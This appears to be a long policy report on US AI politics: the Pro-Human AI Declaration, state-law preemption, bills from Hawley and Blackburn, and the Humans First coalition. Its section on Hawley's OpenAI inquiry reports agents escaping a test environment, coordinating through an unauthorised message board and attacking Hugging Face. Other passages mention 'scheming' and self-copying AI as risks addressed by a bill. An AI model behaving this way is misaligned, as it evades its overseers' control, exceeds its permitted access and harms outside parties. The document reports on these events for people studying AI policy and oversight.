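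The institute's own poll shows how people lean after reading a short description of an unfamiliar technology. The margin was about four to one, which the wording alone probably does not explain. The institute could also cite polls it had not commissioned. YouGov found in March 2025 that 37 per cent of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race, and Quinnipiac University found a month later that 69 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. But such polls do not measure how much people care. In a survey of 2,519 adults from the same month as the statement, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that respondents saw both risks and benefits, and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential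 risk below job losses and damage to human relationships, a result that is more credible because a safety group had no reason to want it.

### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration was made

Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that Tegmark invited the guests to New Orleans himself and had already held a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan. The New Orleans meeting took place under Chatham House Rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Nguyen dates it to early January, but the institute's documents give 26 to 28 January.

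The institute deliberately excluded the large AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that corporate interests had come to dominate every such event she attended because of their size and money. The institute had included industry leaders in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the 23 principles from its conference at Asilomar in California. Nguyen reports that nobody from the industry was invited this time, but the institute's conference page lists the heads of two small AI firms, Connor Leahy of Conjecture and John McElligott of Servitium AI.

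The same page lists two researchers from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Joe Allen of *War Room*, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It also lists people who work on AI's current harms. Ranya Ahmed oversees the technical work on algorithmic justice at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and Calli Schroeder directs the AI and human rights programme at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, wrote in his biography that the tension between AI ethics and AI safety is counterproductive for both sides. Some of the people listed may not have attended, but the institute evidently wanted civil-liberties groups there.

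*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes several earlier workshops at which participants wrote the declaration before the coalition ratified it in New Orleans. The institute wrote the preamble. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped with the drafting. Of those present, 94 per cent approved even the least popular position, and Allen told Nguyen that he was surprised by how quickly they agreed. Some of this agreement must be due to the choice of guests and the earlier drafting. Allen also recalled a consensus that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons, but the published principles mention only weapons of mass destruction.

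Javorsky kept hearing the same argument for agreement during the meeting: "We will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless we get this one right. The argument is strong if superintelligence is close and dangerous. People who doubt that, as many AI ethics scholars do, would take it as a request to put their own subject second.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March, has 33 principles under five themes. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34, probably because the draft repeated a principle on companies' honesty about what their systems can do.

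- **Keeping humans in charge** covers the prohibition on superintelligence, off-switches for powerful systems, and a rule against designing AI that can copy itself or resist shutdown.
- **Avoiding concentration of power** opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts and exemptions from regulation, and asks for AI's economic benefits to be shared broadly.
- **Protecting the human experience** deals with family, faith communities and above all children, and would require companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as suicidal thoughts.
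- **Human agency and liberty** rules out legal personhood for AI, protects speech and religious practice, and gives people rights over their data.
- **Responsibility and accountability for AI companies** would make developers liable for defects and would create criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

Populist conservatives could find their own concerns throughout the list, but so could trade unions and privacy campaigners. The declaration repeats the October prohibition with one small change. It requires consensus only that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, whereas the October signatories wanted consensus that it *will* be. If scientists agreed that a safe method exists but doubted that a company in a hurry would use it, the declaration's safety condition would be met but the October one would not.

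The commitment is also looser. In the Future of Life Institute's document version, signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, so a person can sign while disliking some of them. Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to have more control over their data, for example, endorsed the declaration's "animating vision" but said the provisions on liability would need more work.

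The Future of Life Institute tested the principles on voters before publishing them. For its *New Poll* (2026), Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Given two visions of AI, 80 per cent chose strong oversight and 10 per cent chose fast, lightly regulated development. Among Trump voters, the figures were 73 and 14 per cent. But the first vision combined human control, child protection, privacy and corporate liability, while the second left safety largely to engineers and markets, so voters who wanted both light regulation and protection for children had no suitable option. On a separate question, 69 per cent supported the superintelligence principle and 9 per cent opposed it.

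### Who endorsed the declaration

By November 2026 the declaration had 908 individual endorsers and 313 organisations. These totals alone are a poor measure of its support, because the April list included a travel agency and several school pupils and repeated some names. That list also included many conservatives besides Bannon and Beck: Moore and Kim again, Allen, Geoffrey Miller, Michael Toscano, and Ryan Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington. Toscano's employer, the Institute for Family Studies, and Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders signed as organisations. Hawley, Blackburn and the Heritage Foundation were not on the April list.

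Signatories on the left included the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America and Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded. Nader himself signed, as did Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a leading centre for research on AI's social harms, so some critics of the industry's present conduct did take part. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had also signed by November, although his industry had no part in the drafting. Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats told Nguyen that he could foresee no opposition from the left or the right. However, Dawn reported that White House and Silicon Valley figures had fiercely criticised the institute, saying its "doomerism" would give China the lead.

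No major national civil-rights organisation was on the April list. The ACLU and EPIC were absent, although the institute had listed their staff as participants in New Orleans. The NAACP and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the main coalition of American civil-rights groups, were also absent. Common Cause and Protect Democracy, which work on voting and democratic institutions, did sign, as did the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on human rights. None of the principles in the text mentions discrimination, but the absences do not prove that these groups objected to the text or to the other signatories. An organisation may decline to sign for other reasons, such as a policy against joining statements it did not write.

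The institute first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, had signed. Nguyen later corrected her article because the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body that serves as the union movement's technology arm. The Tech Institute backed "the spirit" of the principles and published its own statement beside them. The statement rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, warned against "dangerous, discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes", and asked lawmakers to protect workers' civil rights.

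## What have Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn done on AI, and with whom?

Hawley and Blackburn helped defeat the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and both have written AI bills since. Hawley works mostly with Democrats. Blackburn says Trump asked for her main proposal.

### How the state-law moratorium failed

The moratorium's supporters put it into Trump's 2025 budget bill. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, but a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. The provision attracted little notice at first, and according to Woolf, opposition grew only after the House had passed it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, heard about it in late June or early July. The Texas legislature, which meets every two years, had just adjourned after passing a law to protect children from AI-related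 harms. Paxton feared that the moratorium would undo that law and wrote an open letter asking the Senate to remove the provision.

Hawley was one of the first senators to oppose the moratorium outright. Chris MacKenzie of ARI summed up his position for Woolf as "we've gotta burn this proposal to the ground". Two other Republicans, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, also rebelled. If every Democrat joined these three, an amendment to delete the moratorium would get 50 votes and fail on a tie, so it would need a fourth Republican to pass. Woolf's list of rebels may be incomplete.

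Ted Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, and the two agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and add some limited exemptions. Bannon and others then contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in proposing an amendment that removed the moratorium. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that the fight went on until about one in the morning, when everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to one on 1 July 2025.

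The margin exaggerates the opposition, because once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters gained little by voting to keep it. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the idea was back by November and Republicans were openly split over it. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws in December.

Safety groups were a small part of a large opposition, which ARI helped coordinate. The Alliance for Secure AI began advertising on 30 June, the day before the vote, which was probably too late to change many minds. Republican senators had more reason to listen to the 17 governors of their own party who had written to Congress, and to child-safety campaigners and state legislators such as Paxton. Union leaders also opposed the moratorium but had most influence with Democrats, whose votes were not in doubt. Bannon's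 intervention is most clearly connected to the result, because the compromise collapsed after it. But Woolf's account of the last hours relies on Beall and MacKenzie, who both work for groups on the winning side.

### Hawley's bills with Democrats

On 29 September 2025, Hawley introduced the bill closest to safety advocates' concerns with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. At the time, the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

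The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needed, including code, training data and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Testers would attack the systems as a skilled criminal or hostile state might, and estimate how likely each was to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, erosion of civil liberties and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it.

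Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy would run the programme, but the bill does not specify which official would impose the fine. The bill contains no approval step, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described a process of "testing and approval". A company that had taken part and handed over its materials could release a model even if the tests went badly. The programme would only give the company a report on the risks.

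Congress would have to pass another law to create any power to stop a dangerous model. The Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing, certification and the monitoring of AI hardware. The programme would also draft options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence, including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

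The bill defines some terms very loosely. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, so an ordinary software fault could count, and trivial failures could obscure the data on real dangers. The bill also defines superintelligence differently from the October 2025 statement that Bannon signed. The statement describes AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, while the bill requires only that an AI match people across most domains. But the bill also requires that the AI be able to work independently for long periods and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control.

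Two safety organisations published support for the bill. In MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called it "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" for AI developers. He argued that if Silicon Valley is right that AI may surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about oversight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) on its governance website. The piece gives one author's personal view that the bill "looks great" apart from a handful of small issues.

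The MIRI post notes that the bill requires disclosure before a company deploys a system, but not before the company trains it or uses it internally, when a superintelligence could already be dangerous. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to begin a training run, so the Department of Energy could perhaps ask for materials early, but a company would have no duty to volunteer them. The post also recommends that the permanent plan cover agreements with other countries, since superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Hawley, by contrast, has introduced legislation to ban trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI development, according to The Daily Signal.

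Hawley's most successful AI bill, the GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act), is about children. He introduced it on 28 October 2025 at a press conference with bereaved parents. Republican Katie Britt and Democrats Blumenthal, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy joined him, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Hawley's office calls the bill his, but *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, from the office of the other lead senator, credits Blumenthal with writing it. Blumenthal argues that Congress's experience with social media shows it should not rely on companies that ask for trust.

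Under the GUARD Act, chatbot companies would have to check users' ages and could not offer AI companions to minors. Chatbots would have to tell every user that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies would also face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves or others, according to Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Since these would be federal crimes, the Justice Department would prosecute them.

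Hawley says the bill does not ban children from using chatbots. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, replies in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the ban covers chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and give emotional support, some of which work as tutors, coaches or therapists. It also objects that the bill infringes free speech and gives parents no say. Whether the bill amounts to a ban depends on how many general-purpose assistants would count as companions. Most people do not regard ChatGPT as a companion, but Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, confided in it before his suicide.

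Hawley's office names four supporters of the bill in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*: the Family Research Council, the National Parents Union, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and RAINN, which campaigns against sexual violence. These are child-protection, parents' and Christian conservative groups. The office adds that there are "more", so AI safety groups may also have backed the bill, but it does not name any.

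Hawley has also tried to make it easier to sue AI companies. In July 2025 he and Blumenthal proposed letting people sue over personal data and creative works that companies had copied to train AI, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025). That autumn he joined Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, on the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by a defective system could sue its maker. The bill would rely mainly on these lawsuits for enforcement.

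When the AI LEAD Act came out, Reason expected two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides to clarify whether AI companies owe their users a duty of care. One of them, Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, will not do so. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that her family was among those that settled with the company in January 2026, while the Raine family's case against OpenAI continues. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over harm from chatbots. A statute would give these families a clearer basis for a claim than they would have if they waited for one court to rule.

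### Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face closely resembled the loss-of-control scenarios in Hawley's evaluation bill. But the bill's ban on deployment would not have prevented it, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The MIRI post had pointed out this gap eight months earlier.

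Hawley chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that oversees disaster management. On 9 September he sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a six-page letter with 16 questions and demanded records by 1 October. His main source was an assessment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), two METR researchers and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that more than 1,200 agents meant to work separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack.

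Hawley's most serious accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. The METR assessment does not establish this, because the researchers did not determine when OpenAI found out. Hawley acknowledged the assessment's limits, complaining that OpenAI had redacted important details and that the researchers could not question the main model involved. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, separately asked that federal cybersecurity agencies get access to OpenAI's information.

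The letter cited researchers who fear that AI threatens human existence, but at a subcommittee hearing on 30 September Hawley said he did not know whether they were right. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him expressing irritation with "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He proposed making companies and users liable when they recklessly design or deploy AI agents that cause harm, and letting prosecutors charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

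He also rejected proposals that, he said, would exempt AI companies from antitrust law and let them work together. This gives safety advocates reason to be uneasy, because an agreement among competitors to slow their race could break antitrust law without an exemption. To a populist, the same agreement looks like a few rich firms colluding. A liability law would give each company a reason to be careful, but it operates only after harm has occurred and requires survivors who can sue, so it is little use against human extinction, the outcome safety advocates fear most.

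### Blackburn's national framework

Blackburn publicly objected that the moratorium could let Big Tech keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", a remark Wilkins quotes in *Trump's Biggest Fans Furious at His Embrace of AI*. She also said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation", though she did not object to federal rules overriding state ones.

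Blackburn told The Daily Signal in January 2026 that Trump had asked for her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would create a single federal rulebook. She said technology companies were contacting her "every single day" to argue against it. The bill is meant to protect the three groups she had named in 2025 and also communities, by which she mainly means places where data centres have pushed up electricity bills.

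Much of the draft comes from other bills. Senator Blackburn's office published a table of contents that lists sections on children's online safety, the GUARD Act as the fifth title, and an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" in the sixth. The sixth title's headings match those of the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill, so she appears to have taken over most of its design. If Congress passed the draft, safety advocates would get the evaluation programme they praised, including federal testing for loss of control, but as part of a much larger law that also bans AI companions for minors and covers copyright, digital replicas of people's voices and the cost of electricity.

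The draft would displace at least some state law. Blackburn describes it as "one rulebook" that answers Trump's call for national standards, which would not leave every state free to write its own rules. How much state law would survive depends on whether federal rules act as a floor, which lets states go further, or as a ceiling, which does not. The draft has a separate section on how its children's online safety rules relate to state laws. In the House, the Democratic co-sponsor of a different bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, released a revised outline on 19 November 2026 that changed the bill from a ceiling to a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, which represents technology companies, had lobbied for a single national standard and against Connecticut's AI law. Like Blackburn, it wants uniform rules, but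 she wants far heavier duties on its members.

Tim Estes of AngelQ, who had spoken at the National Conservatism Conference, thought every part of Trump's coalition except the technology donors could support the draft. The Daily Signal names no safety group among the draft's backers. Safety advocates who fought the moratorium to keep state laws would have reason to hesitate, unless the federal rules were strong enough to justify losing those laws.

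Blackburn has since taken up some of the safety advocates' arguments. Her September 2026 opinion article, *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, begins with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could escape human control. She then described the Hugging Face attack and attempts to use Anthropic's models for biological weapons, and said that senators from both parties were working on a bill about catastrophic risks. But she also repeated that her own draft would ensure that America "wins the global race for AI supremacy", a goal safety advocates would reject, and wished that Congress had passed "light-touch rules" years ago.

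### Where the bills and the senators stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law. NPR reported in September that no federal law governed AI systems or the companies developing them. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

| Proposal | Lead senators | Furthest stage reported |
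|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Commerce Committee received it on 29 September 2025 and had not acted by June 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026; awaiting a Senate vote in late June |
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin, Hawley | Introduced in autumn 2025 |
| Bill on personal data and copyright | Hawley, Blumenthal | Introduced in July 2025 |
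| Liability for AI agents | Hawley | Outlined in September 2026 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn | Still a discussion draft in September 2026 |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Blackburn | Passed by committee by September 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act, on digital replicas | Blackburn | Passed by committee by September 2026 |

The bills' progress has been unhelpful to safety advocates. Committees passed the bills on children and on copying people's voices and likenesses. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the evaluation bill, which safety groups praised, after it went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Even the children's bills face a dispute with the House, which has passed its own package of online safety bills. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called that package "toothless".

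All of the bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. Blackburn is leaving the Senate because she was elected governor of Tennessee on 3 November, with 45.4 per cent of the vote to Democrat Jerri Green's 43.1 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Who is Marsha Blackburn?* (2026). She will keep her seat until her inauguration in January, which lets her choose her temporary replacement, as WPLN News' *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin* (2026) explains. Whoever she appoints will have to win a special election in the autumn of 2027, according to WKNO's *Blackburn pivots to affordability after surviving blue wave as Tennessee governor-elect* (2026).

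Hawley was not up for election and remains a senator for Missouri. If Democrats take over the Senate in January, he will lose the chair of the subcommittee he is using to investigate OpenAI, because the majority party chairs the committees. His habit of working with Democrats such as Blumenthal should matter more then, because Democrats would control the timetable and a Republican co-sponsor would help their bills reach 60 votes.

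### How closely did safety groups work with the two offices?

There is little evidence of direct cooperation. Safety groups endorsed Hawley's evaluation bill, but an endorsement after publication shows only that they liked it. The bill's wording is slightly stronger evidence, because terms such as "scheming" and "loss of control" come from AI safety research, as do the bill's references to AI copying itself or automating its own development. Somebody involved in writing the bill knew that research or took advice from people who did. But these ideas have been public for years, so the wording does not identify an adviser.

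The best evidence of outside influence on a Hawley bill is Chow's report that the Faith Family Technology network, a group of religious conservatives, helped shape his bill on AI companions. Safety groups had some contact with the same religious movement, since ARI publicised faith leaders' opposition to preemption, but this links them to Hawley only indirectly.

Bereaved parents took part in the testimony and public events around the chatbot bill, the GUARD Act. Adam Raine's parents testified to Congress in September 2025, and others stood with Hawley at the bill's launch and watched the committee vote. The METR report strongly influenced the OpenAI inquiry, but METR's researchers had done their work at OpenAI before Hawley opened the inquiry, and he quoted the report as any senator could. Nothing in the coverage suggests that they wrote it for him.

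There is even less evidence for Blackburn. Bannon and others pressed her office over the moratorium. Bannon later signed a statement organised by a safety group, but that does not mean he represented the group in June 2025. The meetings she has described in public are with technology companies, and she told The Daily Signal that she had met "many of them".

Lobbying records are unlikely to settle the question. American law requires lobbyists to report the bills they worked on and whether they contacted the Senate or the House, but not which senators' offices they visited. A filing could show that ARI lobbied on the evaluation bill without showing that it spoke to Hawley's staff.

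The two senators have also stopped short of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which safety advocates asked Bannon and Beck to sign. The closest proposal to it came from Bernie Sanders, who in September 2026 announced a bill to ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, was to sponsor it in the House. Joe Allen had suggested in January that Sanders and Blackburn might one day work together on AI, but AP's report on the bill mentions no Republican sponsor.

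## Why did Humans First split into a left and a right wing?

In January 2026 Joe Allen was helping to set up an organisation meant for supporters of both Bernie Sanders and Marsha Blackburn. Humans First held its first public meetings in March, with one coalition for the left and another for the right. In April it became a conservative group chaired by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

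### How the Center for AI Safety and Joe Allen started the group

By May 2025, Allen was summing up his views on AI as "Humans First," according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. He wanted to bring *War Room* listeners together with disaffected liberals and others who rejected establishment narratives. Allen did not believe, as the people he calls "doomers" do, that AI would end in collective ruin. But he thought their warnings, even if exaggerated, were compelling enough to start a social movement.

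That year he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, and he says they began discussing the new group in the summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California. NBC News, as quoted by Transformer, reported that the centre "incubated" Humans First and gave it a loan to be repaid once the group had raised donations. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, wrote in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that Zhang and Agarwal incorporated a companion lobbying organisation two months later.

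People at the centre asked Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, among others, who could lead the conservative half. He recommended Kremer, whom he valued for her ability to mobilise people and handle the press. Like him, she had started out in the Tea Party, where she led national bus tours. She later founded Women for Trump. After the 2020 election, another of her groups ran a bus tour that ended with the 6 January rally. She helped obtain the rally's permit but took no part in the attack on the Capitol. She still believes the election was stolen. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left coalition.

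The group began its town halls in Florida, where it backed Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights. The state senate had passed the bill, but the speaker of the house would not hold a vote, and Kremer led supporters to his office to demand one.

### What progressives found at the New York town hall

More than fifty people came to a church on Manhattan's Upper West Side for the New York meeting in March. A reporter for the progressive newsletter Spitfire News saw an audience that leaned liberal, with some people wearing merchandise for the city's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani. All three organisers who spoke had a background on the left. Allen, who had left *War Room* to help start the group, sat in a back corner and did not speak. Little of Humans First's right wing was visible that evening, although its social media accounts showed its MAGA members openly.

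The organisers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir. Audience members had worries that both safety groups and ethics scholars would recognise. An engineering student worried about entry-level jobs, and a therapist had patients who took their dilemmas to chatbots that flattered them. One man had come after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. McCoy told them that fighting "Big AI" had given him "weird bedfellows" with whom he agreed on almost nothing else.

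The Spitfire News reporter welcomed the conversation but doubted the politics, since progressives might help pass a federal law that Trump's administration would then probably implement, and officials such as DeSantis could enforce the state laws. The audience had particular reason to care, because nearly everyone raised a hand when asked about mass surveillance, yet Humans First supported the Florida bill, which opponents of age verification were fighting. The organisers mentioned the bill only briefly, in answer to questions. The audience might have been less enthusiastic if it had heard more about the bill, and Kremer later gave roughly this problem as her reason for ending the coalition.

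### Why the coalition ended in April

In April, Humans First announced that Kremer would become chair and that the group would focus only on conservative activists. Progressive staff would "spin out into their own organization", according to the press release quoted in The Dossier (2026).

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the joint group had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right "operate in completely different ways" and use different vocabulary. She put more weight on trust in an interview with Transformer, saying that her supporters and the progressives disagreed about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and that a movement achieves nothing if its members do not trust the people they work with. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* summarises Washington Post reporting that the organisers had reached a similar conclusion.

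Differences in style are a plausible explanation for the split, but they do not explain why the arrangement lasted only a few weeks. The founders knew from the start that the two sides would need different messengers, which is why they created two coalitions. Kremer (2026) was already making her own case to conservatives in The Washington Times on 8 April, where she praised Josh Hawley and Blackburn and told readers that the MAGA movement was not for sale.

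Pressure from the tech right explains the timing better. In March, Schachtel had called Humans First a front for effective altruists infiltrating the right. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks dismissed the group as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", the same phrase that appears in Schachtel's article. Transformer reports that such criticism was mostly confined to X and private conversations in Washington, but concludes that it seems to have played a significant part in the rebranding. Sacks and Marc Andreessen have influence with the president, and Trump tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. Kremer believes he "can be moved on issues", so she had a strong reason to drop partners who might make him less willing to listen. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because nobody in the group has confirmed it, but it is compatible with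 Kremer's account, since a left wing would have made both Trump's voters and his advisers suspicious.

Allen, a conservative who had helped found Humans First, left because the split made it a conservative organisation. He had wanted a movement for people who felt at home in neither party, and he told Transformer that even if nonpartisanship was "a pipe dream", he had never been shy about pursuing one.

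If the group changed to satisfy the tech right, it failed. Schachtel treated the announcement as a confession, and other critics stopped complaining that the group was secretly progressive and began complaining that it was too radical. Nathan Leamer speaks for the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. He compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. In August, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said nobody in Humans First had any access or influence in the White House "at all". Opponents of AI regulation in the administration would have reason to play down Kremer's influence, but there is no evidence of closer ties.

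The left coalition did worse. In August Transformer found that its separation was still unfinished, that neither organisation had named an executive director and that McCoy had left. Kremer's side had meanwhile taken on six advisers and staff, many of them from Trump's campaigns or movement. They included Cathy Latham, who signed a certificate that falsely declared Trump the winner of Georgia in 2020. The partisan coalitions had already worked separately under one umbrella before April, so the formal split may have changed little about how they operated, although the conservatives kept the name.

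### How the New Jersey protest came about

Humans First turned to data centres over the summer and called a national day of protest for 18 July. One demonstration, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, opposed a data centre that CoreWeave plans to build there. Renee Spaziani, a local resident who says she supports neither left nor right, helped organise it after seeing an advertisement on Facebook.

Some progressives thinking of joining had emailed Spaziani beforehand, worried that Humans First also stood for white nationalism, immigration raids, war and attacks on women's rights. She dismissed the worry. She learned only on the day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped organise the 6 January rally, and she told Transformer that her focus was on stopping the data centre.

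More than thirty people protested in wildfire smoke and then heavy rain. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, and few of those who spoke to the reporter knew much about Humans First beyond its name. The group had publicised the day on social media and invited local groups to sign up, but the reporter found no record that it had paid for the advertisements Spaziani saw. Kremer had concluded three months earlier that left and right could not share an organisation, yet people from both sides came to her protest, mostly without knowing who had organised it.

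### Is Humans First astroturf for effective altruists?

Astroturf is a campaign presented as grassroots but created or paid for by an organised interest. Schachtel argues in The Dossier that effective altruists needed a group that did not look like theirs because conservatives distrust them. He points to Zhang and Agarwal's jobs at the Center for AI Safety, and to the more than $12 million that the centre received from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that Dustin Moskovitz funds. He also says that the Humans First website did not name its founders, and that the group's early Instagram account consisted almost entirely of staff from organisations aligned with effective altruism. According to Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), Fox News Digital later found that the first employees listed in the incorporation records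 were staff from the centre.

Schachtel is largely right about the group's origin. Allen contributed the name and much of the idea, but a professional safety organisation incorporated the group, lent it money and went looking for a conservative to lead the right, so "grassroots" is a poor description. The group did not keep this secret, however. When the Spitfire News reporter asked about funding in New York, an organiser said that the centre had incubated the group.

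Kremer denies that effective altruists control her. She said she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months before the summer. She told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to the centre for several years, and that the group had already separated from the centre when she joined. Her last point is hard to reconcile with Steinhauser's recollection that people from the centre were looking for a conservative leader when he suggested her. She also accused her critics of taking money from "big AI". Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and Leamer's super PAC depends on AI investors, so her critics also represent organised interests, though this does not make their evidence false.

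The only funding link on record between Moskovitz and Humans First is indirect. By Transformer's count, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave the centre more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. The centre later made its loan to Humans First. Kremer said in the summer that the group had not repaid the loan and planned to do so over the following months, but she would not disclose the amount. Humans First did not answer a question about other funders.

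Effective altruist money therefore probably helped to start the group, because grants from those years could still have supported the centre in 2026. The record does not show that Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving decided to fund Humans First, knew of the loan or had any say over the group's message. Humans First also asked politicians to refuse money from a list of companies that included Anthropic, in which Moskovitz has invested, and this is some evidence against donor control. The size and terms of the loan matter more. A group that relied on the centre's money for most of a year would find it hard to defy the centre, whereas a small advance would give the centre little influence.

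Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which gives it a conflict of interest here. But it agrees with Schachtel about who incorporated the group, and it reported the unpaid loan, which embarrasses Humans First. Its favourable picture of the New Jersey protest warrants more caution because it comes from one reporter at one event.

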